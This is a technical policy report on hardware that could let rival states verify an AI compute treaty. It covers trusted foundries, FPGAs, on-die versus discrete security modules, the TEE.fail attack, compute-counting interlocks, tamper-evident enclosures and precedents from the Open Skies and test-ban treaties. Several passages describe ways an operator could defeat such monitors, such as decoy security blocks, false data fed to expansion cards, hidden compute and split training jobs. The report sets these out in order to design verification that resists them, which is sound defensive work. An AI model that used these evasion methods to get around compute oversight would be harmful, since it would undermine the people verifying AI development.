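If the rivals cannot agree on a location, each could manufacture the same approved design at home. Both the American and Chinese industries are capable of this, and according to War on the Rocks, the Chinese foundry SMIC has even made 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines. But an American and a Chinese foundry would have different cell libraries, so each would need its own layout and masks, and inspectors would have to check both versions against the approved design.

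If two foundries make the chips, the states could avoid choosing between them by putting one from each beside every AI chip and requiring both signatures on each report. A false report would then require both chips to be compromised, but a single compromised chip could still leak secrets or refuse to sign. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea on a larger scale, in a device with 120 purchased security chips that protects its keys as long as at least one chip is not compromised.

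The states could also divide the work by component. Petrie and Aarne designed the guarantee processor and the secure enclosure to function separately, partly so that different parties could make them. Each state would then build one part but would still have to check the other's.

Split manufacturing divides the production of a chip between two foundries. One makes the transistors and perhaps the lowest wires, and the other adds the remaining wiring. A saboteur in the first foundry sees millions of transistors without knowing how they will connect, and so has more difficulty working out where to put a Trojan. The US intelligence research agency IARPA began funding work on this approach in 2011.

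Researchers have since found ways to guess the missing connections. Design software tends to place connected gates close together, so an attacker can start with the nearest ones. Mavroudis and colleagues add that an analogue Trojan has evaded split manufacturing. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) proposes adding gates that lock the circuit to prevent such guessing. The missing connections supply the correct key, so the first foundry never sees it.

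Split manufacturing suits a company that wants to hide its design from a supplier. Under a treaty, A's foundry might make the transistors, but A's government would also want to approve the complete wiring before production, so the foundry could then know everything the method is supposed to hide. The states could approve several versions of the wiring and choose one at random after A had made the transistors, but this would add to the cost of masks and inspection.

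B's foundry, which would add the wiring, would know the whole design too. It could not easily add transistors, but it might disable an alarm by changing a few connections. The two factories would also have to align their work to within a fraction of a micrometre and exchange partly finished wafers. Split manufacturing therefore adds a lot of expense and little protection for an openly published module.

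### Programmable chips bought on the open market

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the customer configures after buying it, using a file called a bitstream. The manufacturer does not know what each customer will build, so it cannot easily prepare a Trojan for a particular design. A customer can also have the design software arrange the circuit differently each time, so nobody can predict which part of the chip will hold a key. Andrew Huang, the engineer who developed the infrared inspection method, used an FPGA in his open handheld device Precursor partly for these reasons.

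Loading the design onto purchased FPGAs would be the quickest way to obtain working modules. OpenTitan's developers already test their design on FPGA boards, and the two states could buy the chips anonymously from many distributors. But FPGAs large enough for the whole design cost hundreds of dollars or more each, so 100,000 would cost tens of millions. Most leading FPGA manufacturers are American, although China has several of its own.

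A general backdoor could still work without knowledge of the customer's design, for example by copying the bitstream or disabling the chip on command. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported finding a secret key that unlocked undocumented functions in the ProASIC3, an FPGA with military uses. Its maker, Microsemi, denied building in a backdoor. In 2020 researchers in Germany broke the encryption that protects bitstreams in a widely used family of Xilinx FPGAs, and no update can fix the chips already in use. A prover could use such a flaw to load a false design into its own modules.

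Nuclear researchers have also encountered the limits of FPGAs. In 2015 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser's group used a commercial FPGA board to build an information barrier for checking warheads. The software was open source, but the processor, the bitstream and the board's circuit were proprietary. FPGAs would still be a reasonable choice for the interim modules that Aarne and Petrie expect.

### Processors from before anyone knew their use

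*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes their next prototype, which used an Apple IIe computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors. They argue that nobody at that time could plausibly have planted a flaw to defeat an inspection system that did not yet exist. The chip also has too little computing power to hide much malicious software, and enthusiasts have photographed the whole circuit and rebuilt it transistor by transistor.

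The prototype counts gamma rays from an object and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. It then compares the count *M* in each group with the count *T* from a trusted reference object:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{(M_i - T_i)^2}{T_i}$$

A large total means the objects differ. Kütt and Glaser made 150 measurements of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added, and the results clearly separated the two. Each measurement took two to three minutes, and the recorded spectra were essentially as good as those from a modern detector system. The program needs only about 4,000 bytes.

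They achieved this by simplifying the task enough for a one-megahertz processor to handle. They tested the device on laboratory sources rather than warheads. The device also combined old parts with new circuit cards they had built, with openly published designs. These cards included a commercial converter that turned each detector pulse into a number. A hidden function in that converter could falsify the measurement before it reached the trusted processor.

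A 6502 would make a poor root of trust. One elliptic-curve signature takes roughly 4,000 multiplications of 256-bit numbers, each of which requires 1,024 single-byte multiplications. The processor has no multiplication instruction and would need perhaps 100 clock cycles for each single-byte multiplication. A signature would therefore take about 400 million cycles, or nearly seven minutes at 1 MHz. This might be acceptable for one report a day, but the chip has nowhere to store a secret key, and its large transistors would be easy to probe.

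A treaty would also need a reliable supply of old processors. The 6502 is still in production, but newly made chips lack the protection that age gives old ones. Inspectors would have to prove that supposedly old chips are not recent copies. Kütt and Glaser suggest doing this with X-ray images or by confirming where the parts came from. Old processors would be more useful for simple jobs around the module, such as monitoring the alarm wires in an enclosure or checking that two signing chips agree.

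## Separate module or block inside the AI chip

Making the security module a separate chip would let two rival states choose its foundry. It would also make the module much easier to check than an on-die block, which a rival would struggle to check. However, an on-die block is hard to remove or deceive, and the owner of a separate module might route data around it or feed it false readings.

### What each placement can observe

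The wires inside a chip are so small that tampering with them takes equipment such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and rebuilds circuits at nanometre scale. An on-die block can read the signals on those wires directly, including the AI chip's instructions and the contents of its memory. As Petrie and Aarne point out, the same masks print the block and the rest of the chip, so nobody can divert a batch of chips before the block is added.

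A separate module can usually measure only what crosses the edge of the AI chip, such as network traffic and power use. Baker and colleagues explain that inspectors then have to infer the chip's activity from outside, and that an owner could hide some work within the margin of error.

The discrete module is better in most other respects. Engineers can keep it small, publish its whole design and attach it to chips already in use. They can also replace it cheaply, whereas an unfixable flaw in an on-die block would force the owner to replace the entire AI chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips would cost about $600 billion.

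Commercial pressure also discourages hardware companies from building the on-die block. A security expert told Baker and colleagues that it is very hard to persuade these companies to give up performance for security. A separate module does not slow down the AI chip's design or delay its release.

| | On-die block | Discrete module |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | Signals inside the AI chip | Traffic, power use and any memory it has permission to read |
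| How an owner might defeat it | Alter the chip with nanometre-scale tools or exploit a design flaw | Unplug it, route data around it or feed it false data |
| What inspectors have to check | The block and every part of the AI chip that could bypass it | The module, its connections and the enclosure around them |
| Whose help the states need | The AI chip's designer | Server and network companies, and often the chip designer too |
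| Chips already in use | Cannot have one | Can have one |

### Why a perfect copy may prove little

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a chip designer could put the guarantee processor in a self-contained block and publish only that block's design, much as Caliptra is an open block inside larger chips. Inspectors could delayer a sample of AI chips and compare the block with its published design. But even a block that matches could have no working connection to the rest of the chip, making it the kind of decoy that Baker and colleagues warn about.

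A dishonest designer could arrange this in several ways:

- The open block checks the approved firmware and signs a report about it, while a hidden circuit starts the AI chip with different firmware.
- The block counts operations from signals that a concealed circuit has invented, so the count looks plausible but omits most of the work.
- The block's connections are genuine, but another processor on the chip can overrule it.

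Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each GPU. Petrie and Aarne note that some of these processors run a system with access to everything on the chip. Inspectors would have to check every processor that could change the firmware or the memory.

To trust an operation count, inspectors would have to trace the block's inputs to all 192 of the main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, then confirm that no other circuit does arithmetic. They would have to examine most of the die, whose features are far smaller than those of the 28-nanometre chip on which Puschner and colleagues missed three changes. The designer would also have to disclose much more than the open block. Baker and colleagues think this might harm designers less than it appears, because thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading AI chip designs.

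Tests on a working chip would catch the crudest decoys. Inspectors could load firmware with an invalid signature and confirm that the chip does not start, or run a known calculation and check the chip's count of the work done. A chip with a hidden trigger could pass both tests and misbehave later. A separate power meter would make this kind of cheating riskier, because a chip that did twice the work it reported would probably draw more power than the reported work required.

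Designers could also make the AI chip depend on the block, for example by having the block hold a key that decrypts the chip's firmware. Petrie and Aarne observe that spreading security functions throughout a chip makes them harder to disable, but also harder for outsiders to audit.

### Physical attacks on commercial trusted execution

Many processors from Intel, AMD and Nvidia already have on-die security circuits that could sign reports for a treaty. These circuits create a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine and attests to which code is running inside it. Cloud customers use these environments to keep their data private from the cloud provider.

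An October 2025 article in Ars Technica, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, describes TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to the machine. It works against every Intel processor that supports the company's current trusted execution systems. An attacker who obtains the signing key can read or alter a protected program while assuring its owner that the machine is secure. The attacker can also use a processor from another company to produce attestation reports that appear to come from protected Intel hardware. Nvidia's reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine, so an attacker can borrow a valid report from one GPU to impersonate another.

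*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* also reports that Intel and AMD exclude physical access from the threats their products address. Meta, which uses AMD's system for WhatsApp, replied that its additional protections would stop an attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that TEE.fail could extract secrets from the AMD system.

Excluding physical attacks makes some sense for a cloud company that guards its own building, but not under a treaty, where the prover has physical control of the machine. Newer products address part of the problem. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 central processors. But the Intel and AMD systems that TEE.fail defeated also encrypt their memory, so encryption alone is not enough.

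Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, identifies problems that would remain even if nobody could open the machine. The vendor puts the root keys into the chips and could keep copies. Outsiders cannot audit the hardware, which Gloria Z considers the biggest problem. An attestation also covers only one isolated program, so the operator could start another beside it and not declare it. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and the operator hides 1% of their work:

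$$\frac{10^{24}}{100 \times 10^{15}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 116\ \text{days}$$

The hidden work would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict limit in one proposed treaty, in under four months.

Petrie and Aarne still see a use for these environments while engineers develop better hardware, provided that inspections, other sensors and national intelligence back them up. That seems right for an interim arrangement, because the circuits are already in many data centres.

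### Four places for a discrete module

A data centre has several existing components that engineers could replace with a treaty version. Petrie and Aarne compare the main candidates.

| Position | What it could observe | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network card | Data passing between servers | Data has to pass through it, and operators can already swap in another maker's card | Misses traffic on direct links between AI chips |
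| Server management module | Power use and perhaps memory | Plugs in, and has little effect on the AI chip's speed | Is off the main data path, so false data is easier to supply |
| Expansion card | Memory contents | Fits a spare slot in an existing server | Other components could falsify what it reads |
| Memory chiplet | Everything the AI chip stores in that memory | Is hard to bypass, because the AI chip needs the memory to work | Has to go in when the factory assembles the AI chip |

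A prover could feed false data to an expansion card. The card requests the contents of the AI chip's memory and receives them through components that the prover controls, so a skilled prover could intercept the request and return data from a permitted job. Nvidia's current trusted execution mode also blocks outside devices from reading the memory, so the card and this mode can't be used together unless Nvidia changes the mode.

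It is harder to give the network card false information about the traffic it carries, and Petrie and Aarne consider the card the most promising component for an outside team to modify. They estimate that designing an open guarantee processor for it would take 10 to 40 person-years. But large cloud companies have their own network hardware and protocols, which would be expensive to replace.

A treaty network card would be good at showing how many racks worked together, but it would also have a serious blind spot, because it would show little of what happened inside each rack. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) argues that such devices have to intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. But in Nvidia's NVL72 rack from 2024, 72 GPUs exchange data over direct links that bypass the network card. One such rack running at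 full speed for a year could perform roughly 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, over half the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

AI chips keep their working data in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips inside the same package. A processor in the stack could take snapshots of this data and repeat randomly chosen calculations to check the results. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2025 workshop paper by James Petrie that develops the idea. Memory companies are already trying to add computing circuits to these stacks, but for speed rather than verification. Such a memory chiplet falls between a separate module and a block inside the AI chip, because a company other than the AI chip's maker can produce it, but nobody can add it to a finished AI chip.

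### How the interlock works

Petrie and Aarne's answer to the bypass problem is an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the AI chip. An owner who disconnects it also cuts off the chip's work. With a total limit on computation, it could operate as follows:

1. *Declaration.* The operator lists the AI chips that will work together and which of them will exchange data.
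2. *Keys.* Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its approved partners. It generates a random session key, encrypts it for each partner and sends it.
3. *Clean start.* The operator switches every AI chip off for long enough to clear its memory. Each interlock then sets its operation count to zero.
4. *Sending.* Data leaving an AI chip enters a buffer, where the guarantee processor can read it. The interlock attaches its log of operations and encrypts everything.
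5. *Receiving.* The partner's interlock decrypts the data, confirms who sent it and updates its own log before passing the data on.
6. *Release.* When results leave the cluster, the guarantee processor signs a statement that the total stayed below the limit. If the treaty allows enforcement, it can also block results that exceed the limit.

The log needs a separate entry for each chip. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the data back. If A adds B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the chips performed only 3,000. Each interlock therefore keeps the highest count *c<sub>i</sub>* it has received for each chip *i*:

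$$c_i \leftarrow \max\big(c_i,\; c_i^{\text{received}}\big), \qquad \text{total} = \sum_i c_i$$

A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small beside the data that AI chips normally exchange.

A cheater could also split a large job into several smaller ones by saving the results of one job and loading them into the next as ordinary data. The interlock could reject outside data unless an auditor had approved it or had first seen its hash some time earlier. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per job and a three-month delay, a cheater would need at least 30 months to reach 10<sup>27</sup>.

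The interlock gives reliable evidence about data movement but does not observe the arithmetic inside the AI chip. The count in each log therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as the chip's own counters, which a dishonest designer could falsify. It is safer to assume that the chip ran at top speed for the whole session. This overstates the work, and it is safe only if the states know the true top speed. Baker and colleagues warn that an untrusted designer might misstate a chip's performance, so inspectors would have to measure it themselves.

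Encryption becomes more expensive closer to the AI chip because more data passes through. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte. For an H100, which can perform 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations per second, the share of its computing power this represents is

$$\frac{75 \times \text{bytes per second}}{1.98 \times 10^{15}}$$

| Position of the interlock | Data per second | Computing power equivalent to the encryption |
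|---|---|---|
| Between the AI chip and its memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
| On the direct links to other AI chips | 900 GB | 3% |
| On the slower connection to the rest of the server | 128 GB | 0.5% |

Dedicated encryption circuits could do this work more efficiently. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne think operators would tolerate a cost increase of 1% or 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with strong political support. Encrypting the direct links would therefore be affordable under a treaty, while encrypting all memory traffic would need strong political support. Either option requires changing hardware close to the AI chip, and much of that hardware is proprietary.

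An interlock on the slower server connection is more practical today. Wang et al. (2025) built a prototype, ccAI, that protects AI computing by processing the data packets on this connection. Its design is close to an interlock, but it would not cover the direct links between AI chips.

### Enclosures that reveal tampering or respond to it

An interlock is of little use if the owner can reach the wires between it and the AI chip, so the secure enclosure has to surround both.

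A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors whether someone has opened it. It can rely on seals and cameras, and it probably needs no battery. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to AI hardware would take 2 to 10 person-years and could produce something usable within one to three years. Attackers have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but it would be difficult to do this undetected across much of a data centre. Tamper-evident enclosures are therefore suitable for guarding against covert cheating.

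A tamper-responsive enclosure immediately erases its keys or permanently disables the AI chip when it detects tampering. The states would need this type if the device also had to stop an owner who broke the agreement openly. If the enclosure has a wire mesh, the device measures the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance, which changes when a drill cuts through. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation or sudden changes in voltage and temperature. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off.

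False alarms are a serious drawback of this approach. Even if each of 100,000 enclosures had one false alarm per century, the owner would lose about 1,000 AI chips a year. A rival who found a way to trigger the alarm could destroy many more. Two states that only want to verify compliance should therefore choose tamper-evident enclosures, and have the device do no more than erase its keys.

A **physical unclonable function** can derive the device's key from irregularities in the enclosure's walls instead of differences between transistors, so drilling through a wall should destroy the key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends exploring this as a way to avoid batteries. Petrie and Aarne point out that deriving the key can take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds, and that the key is exposed to probes while the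 chip uses it. They also note that losing the key disables the AI chip only if the chip needs something that the key decrypts, such as its firmware, and that one leaked copy of that firmware could unlock every device.

The strongest certified enclosures protect devices that store cryptographic keys. FIPS 140 is a US government standard for such devices, and level 4 is its highest rating. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne found only four devices with this rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, but the makers had published little about how the devices are defended, and Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available. Certification also does not cover every route to the keys. In 2001, researchers at Cambridge extracted keys from an older IBM device through flaws in its software, without opening the enclosure.

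### Heat and repairs

An Nvidia B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to get out through the enclosure. One option is to put a thin protective layer between the chip and its cooling plate. The temperature difference across the layer is

$$\Delta T = \frac{P\,t}{k\,A}$$

where *P* is the heat flow, *t* the layer's thickness, *k* its thermal conductivity and *A* its area. The B200 has about 1,600 square millimetres of silicon. A layer of ordinary plastic film 0.1 millimetres thick, with a conductivity of 0.3 watts per metre per degree, would add about 250°C and ruin the chip. A material that conducts heat 17 times better would add about 15°C, which might be manageable.

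The alternative is to enclose the cooling plate as well, which requires openings for air or liquid. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal foam that leaves no straight path for a probe. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could transfer heat through the wall to a second loop outside.

A larger enclosure, around a whole server or rack, makes cooling easier but repairs harder. Hardware faults interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s about six times a day. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have about ten faults a year, while a chip sealed on its own would have one every seven years. A restart clears some faults, and the owner could install spare chips in advance. But inspectors would still have to attend many repairs, because each one gives the owner an excuse to open the enclosure.

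The largest possible enclosure is the building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities to protect AI models from hostile states, with strict internal partitions and one-way data links. RAND considers them feasible with existing technology. They protect the owner from outsiders, so a treaty version would also need the verifier's own guards and seals to protect against the owner.

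### Prototypes and tests

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) tests radio waves as an alternative to wire meshes. A transmitter fills a metal case with radio waves, and a receiver records the pattern of reflections. Inserting an object changes the pattern and sets off an alarm. Under ideal conditions, the prototype detected a needle 0.1 millimetres wide inserted 16 millimetres into the case. In a running server, the needle had to be one millimetre wide and inserted 40 millimetres for the prototype to detect it reliably over ten days. The method would need improvement before it could catch fine probes in a working data centre. Petrie and Aarne note that the tests used only metal probes.

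*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) identifies another weakness. A determined attacker could build or simulate a copy of the case and practise hiding the change. The newer design adds a surface that alters how it reflects radio waves, which makes the correct pattern harder to predict.

Tests of physical destruction have had mixed results. In the BSides Las Vegas conference talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), four of eight trials destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The talk presents the method as effective when properly set up, but using it in a data centre would also require safety permits and containment.

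Companies are also developing complete enclosures. In a recruitment notice, jonathan h says that TamperSec's product prevents even nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips, but the notice includes no test results. A group listed by PL Network says it has demonstrated prototypes of open, tamper-proof computing hardware. Two governments would need to test such products with their own attacks before relying on them.

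### How long each placement would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an on-die guarantee processor would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, counting from when manufacturers start work.

| Stage | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the circuit to all leading AI chip designs | 1 year | 4 years |
| Waiting for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
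| Total | 3.7 years | 7.9 years |

The waiting time depends on how quickly the world adds computing power. If the total grows by a factor *g* each year, the share that today's chips provide after *t* years is

$$\text{share} = g^{-t}$$

Petrie and Aarne used data from the research group Epoch AI that showed growth of about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, the older chips' share falls to 11% after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) put the growth in the computing power of AI chips sold at about 2.5-fold a year. If the total grows at the same rate, the older chips would reach those shares after about 2.5 and 3.5 years. The whole estimate would then be 3.5 to 7.5 years, which is close to the original range. Manufacturers that started at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2030 and mid-2034.

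A treaty could itself delay the change. If it slowed growth to 1.5-fold a year, the wait would grow to between 5.5 and 8 years. The older chips would also keep their full computing power even as their share fell, so the states would still have to monitor or destroy them.

Discrete modules could arrive sooner than on-die blocks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate two to four years for deployment if integration is straightforward. Two states that needed verification this decade would therefore have to start with discrete modules in tamper-evident enclosures. They could ask chip designers to include an open on-die block in later generations and keep the discrete modules alongside it. A decoy on-die block would then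 have to produce reports that matched the measurements of a discrete module the chip designer did not make.

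## How rival states have jointly certified shared monitoring equipment

Rival states have jointly certified cameras and seismometers, but there is no public record of them certifying a security chip together. Under the Open Skies Treaty, Russia, the United States and their allies examined the aircraft they used to photograph one another. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a network of monitoring stations, many of them in nuclear-armed states. The aircraft and the stations both went into regular use, unlike the jointly built nuclear measuring systems.

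### Certifying an Open Skies aircraft

The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory and take pictures. It came into force in 2002 and eventually had 34 members. *Open Skies Treaty* (Bell and Wier, 2019) counts 1,426 flights by the start of 2019.

The observing state is like a verifier and the observed state is like a prover, and their fears resemble those about a security module. The observed state worries that the aircraft carries hidden spying equipment, and the observing state worries that the cameras will not show what is really there.

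The treaty limits what each sensor can see. The limits in the table come from Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002).

| Sensor | Finest detail allowed on the ground | Target for testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Photographic and video cameras | 30 centimetres | Groups of black and white bars of different widths |
| Infrared line scanner | 50 centimetres | Hot targets that the members developed later |
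| Sideways-looking radar | 3 metres | Metal corner reflectors |

Every sensor also has to be commercially available to all members, so a suspicious state can buy one and study it at home.

Before a new type of aircraft can fly a mission, the state that owns it has to let the others examine it. The annexes appear in Uradni list (2004), Slovenia's official gazette, and in Likumi.lv's *Treaty on Open Skies*, from Latvia's legislation website. They set out the following procedure:

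1. *Notice.* The owner announces a seven-day event at least 60 days ahead. Up to 40 foreign experts can attend, with no more than four from any one state.
2. *Documents.* At least 14 days before the event, the owner sends photographs of each sensor, a description of every part and instructions for using it.
3. *Ground examination.* The experts have up to three eight-hour periods to examine the aircraft. The owner has to open compartments and remove panels where necessary. Visitors can take measurements and keep their notes without showing them to the owner, but they must not damage or alter anything.
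4. *Flight test.* The aircraft flies over the targets, which the visitors can check for themselves. They can also watch the owner's staff develop the film.
5. *Report.* The owner and the visitors analyse the results together and write a joint report. If they cannot agree on it, the aircraft stays out of use until they do. States that did not attend cannot reject the conclusions.

The camera test has a clear answer. The experts look for the narrowest bars they can still tell apart in the picture, and the width of one bar is the camera's resolution at that height. Because a camera sees less detail from higher up, they can then work out how low the aircraft may fly. In simplified form:

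$$H_{\min} = H_{\text{test}} \times \frac{30\ \text{cm}}{G}$$

*G* is the width of the narrowest visible bars. If a camera shows 20-centimetre bars from 2,000 metres, the aircraft has to stay above 3,000 metres during missions. The members can therefore accept a camera sharper than the limit.

A state has to present only one aircraft of each type with the same set of sensors. An inspection before each flight covers the others. When the observing state brings its own aircraft, the observed state can send ten inspectors aboard for up to eight hours with X-ray machines, ultrasound scanners and logic analysers, which record signals in digital circuits. They check that the equipment matches what the members certified and that nothing else is on board. The observed state can forbid the flight if the observing state cannot resolve a discrepancy.

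Inspectors could leave a listening device in the aircraft. Both sides therefore list every tool before the inspection, escorts accompany the inspectors, and the aircraft's owner checks afterwards that they have removed everything they brought.

### When the observed state supplies the aircraft

An observed state can refuse the visitor's aircraft and provide its own. This is like a prover supplying the module that will monitor it, and the treaty has several rules to protect the observing state:

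- The aircraft has to carry every category of sensor at the maximum permitted capability, unless the two sides agree otherwise. Its radar has to be able to separate objects six metres apart.
- Five inspectors from the observing state can spend up to eight hours comparing the sensors with the certified ones.
- The observing state can demand a demonstration flight of up to two hours over test targets. If the results are poor, it can wait for repairs, accept other sensors or cancel the mission without losing one of its permitted flights.
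- Its representatives fly on the aircraft and direct the sensors. They can also operate the sensors themselves if they give notice beforehand.
- It receives the original film. If the aircraft produces two originals, the observing state chooses which one to keep.

The last rule stops the supplier from giving its rival the worse copy. When the observing state has brought the aircraft, the observed state chooses, so the rule works in both directions. The crew cannot transmit pictures during the flight, and both sides watch as the film goes into sealed containers. Any other member can request a copy of the film.

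These rules make it hard to give an observer bad pictures undetected, but they depend heavily on people from both states being on the aircraft for the few hours that matter. A security module has to work unattended for years, so the states could copy the inspection rules but not the constant supervision.

### From film to digital cameras

The original Open Skies rules assumed black-and-white film. By 2010 Kodak had stopped making two of its three Open Skies films, according to OSCE's *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010), a presentation by the treaty's working group on sensors. The group had restarted in 2005 after more than seven years of inactivity. It invited seven camera manufacturers to show their products. The United States arranged test flights with several digital sensors and gave the images to all members. The members tested procedures at workshops before adopting them.

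*The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* (Spitzer, 2018) dates the rules for digital cameras to May 2010. Russia certified the first digital system in 2014, about nine years after the group restarted. Russian and American specialists were central to the work.

Digital cameras raised some of the same difficulties for the treaty as a security chip would. Unlike a film camera, a digital camera might secretly store a second, sharper picture, so the working group had to agree on how to handle and erase data as well as how to measure sharpness. Brookings' *The case for open skies* (2016) explains that a state with a new digital sensor also had to demonstrate how it processed and copied images, and let the other states examine its processing systems.

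Some American officials still objected when Russia asked to put digital sensors on another aircraft. In 2016 Vincent Stewart, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that digital techniques would give Russia a significant advantage. Brookings reports that officials from the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff found the sensors within the treaty's limits. Bell and Wier add that Russia could apply the same techniques to commercial satellite images. Examining the camera could not fully settle the objection, because it was partly about what Russia could do with permitted pictures.

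### The 2018 dispute and the withdrawals

Russia next sought approval for a new aircraft, the Tu-214. Shephard Media's *Russia begins Tu-214ON certification* (2018) describes a preliminary event in May 2018 with four demonstration flights. TASS, Russia's state news agency, reported that 72 experts from 23 states examined the aircraft near Moscow in September.

Every delegation except the American one signed the report. The members had approved the same camera for two other Russian aircraft in 2016 (Reif 2018, *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*). The head of the US delegation gave no reason for refusing on 11 September. A senior official later told the Senate that the government had needed to consult more technical experts. The United States announced on 19 September that it would approve the aircraft and did so five days later.

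The unanimity rule protected each state from having to accept equipment it distrusted, but it also let a single state stop the process without explaining why. For a security module, the two governments could keep the veto but require the objecting state to name the part or test it disputes. A state with a secret reason could ask for a particular test or design change without revealing what it knows.

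The treaty's larger disputes were about where aircraft could fly, not equipment. No regular flights took place in 2018 because Georgia would not accept a schedule that included a Russian flight over its territory. SIPRI records that the United States had complained for years about Russian restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. The United States left the treaty on 22 November 2020, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that US officials also considered satellite images a better option.

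Russia announced on 15 January 2021 that it would begin leaving too. The European Leadership Network's *Open Skies in the Arctic* (2021) notes that Russia offered to reconsider if the United States returned. Russia had asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass their images to Washington, and was not satisfied with the answers. It formally left in December 2021. The other members remain in the treaty.

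Bell and Wier write that no member of the Open Skies Treaty ever tried to use prohibited technology on a flight. They were arguing for the treaty, and successful cheating would have left no record. But neither the United States nor Russia withdrew because it had discovered sabotaged cameras. Certification can therefore work for years and still not save an agreement when relations worsen.

A state that withdraws from a treaty can also put the equipment to other uses. Janes' *Russia to retrofit and rerole Open Skies aircraft* reports that Russia planned to give its two Tu-214s new roles. If a state left an AI treaty, it would still have thousands of security modules in its data centres and could take them apart at leisure. The other state should therefore be able to revoke the modules' keys immediately, and neither should put anything in a module that it would be unwilling to let its rival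 study.

### Monitoring stations on a rival's soil

A test-ban monitoring station is more like a security module than an aircraft is, because it runs continuously in a country that may have something to hide. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, has a planned network of 321 stations that record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air and radioactive particles or gases. Local operators run the stations. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, sets the specifications and certifies the stations.

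After its equipment is installed, a station is tested to make sure it meets all the technical specifications and operates reliably. CTBTO also requires that the station's data be authenticated, protected against tampering, and sent to Vienna without interruption. Certification can take years. An infrasound station on the French island of Guadeloupe, installed in 2009, was still waiting for certification in 2020, according to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*.

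The CTBTO reviews a station's certification again, a process it calls revalidation, if new equipment or a renovation significantly affects what the station can detect or the quality of its data. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 11 revalidations in 2025, including one of an American station. Staff or contractors also made maintenance visits to two stations in China that year. A treaty module would need the same kind of review after a firmware update or a move to another server.

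At the end of 2025, 293 of the 321 stations were certified. Another eight were installed but not certified, two were under construction, and construction had not started on the other 18. The treaty assigns 37 stations to the United States, 31 to Russia and 11 to China, a total of 79. At least 51 of those 79 were certified, since only 28 stations worldwide were not.

Russian officials say their country's share is complete. China gained a certified infrasound station in 2025, and CTBTO reported in April 2026 that the United States was close to finishing its share with a station in Antarctica.

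All this has happened under a treaty that is not yet in force. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* reports 178 ratifications, but nine of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty are not among them. They include the United States and China, which signed but never ratified, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Rivals can therefore build and certify monitoring equipment before they accept a binding agreement. Two states could do the same with security modules, although each would be less willing to admit foreign equipment to its AI data centres than to a remote seismic vault.

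### Who signs the data and who holds the keys

The host could try to alter a station's data on the way to Vienna. To prevent this, the station signs them close to the sensor. A seismic station's data take the following route:

1. The sensor measures the movement of the ground, and a digitiser turns the measurement into numbers.
2. The equipment combines a short stretch of these numbers with the time, the name of the channel and a set of warning flags.
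3. It signs the result with its private key.
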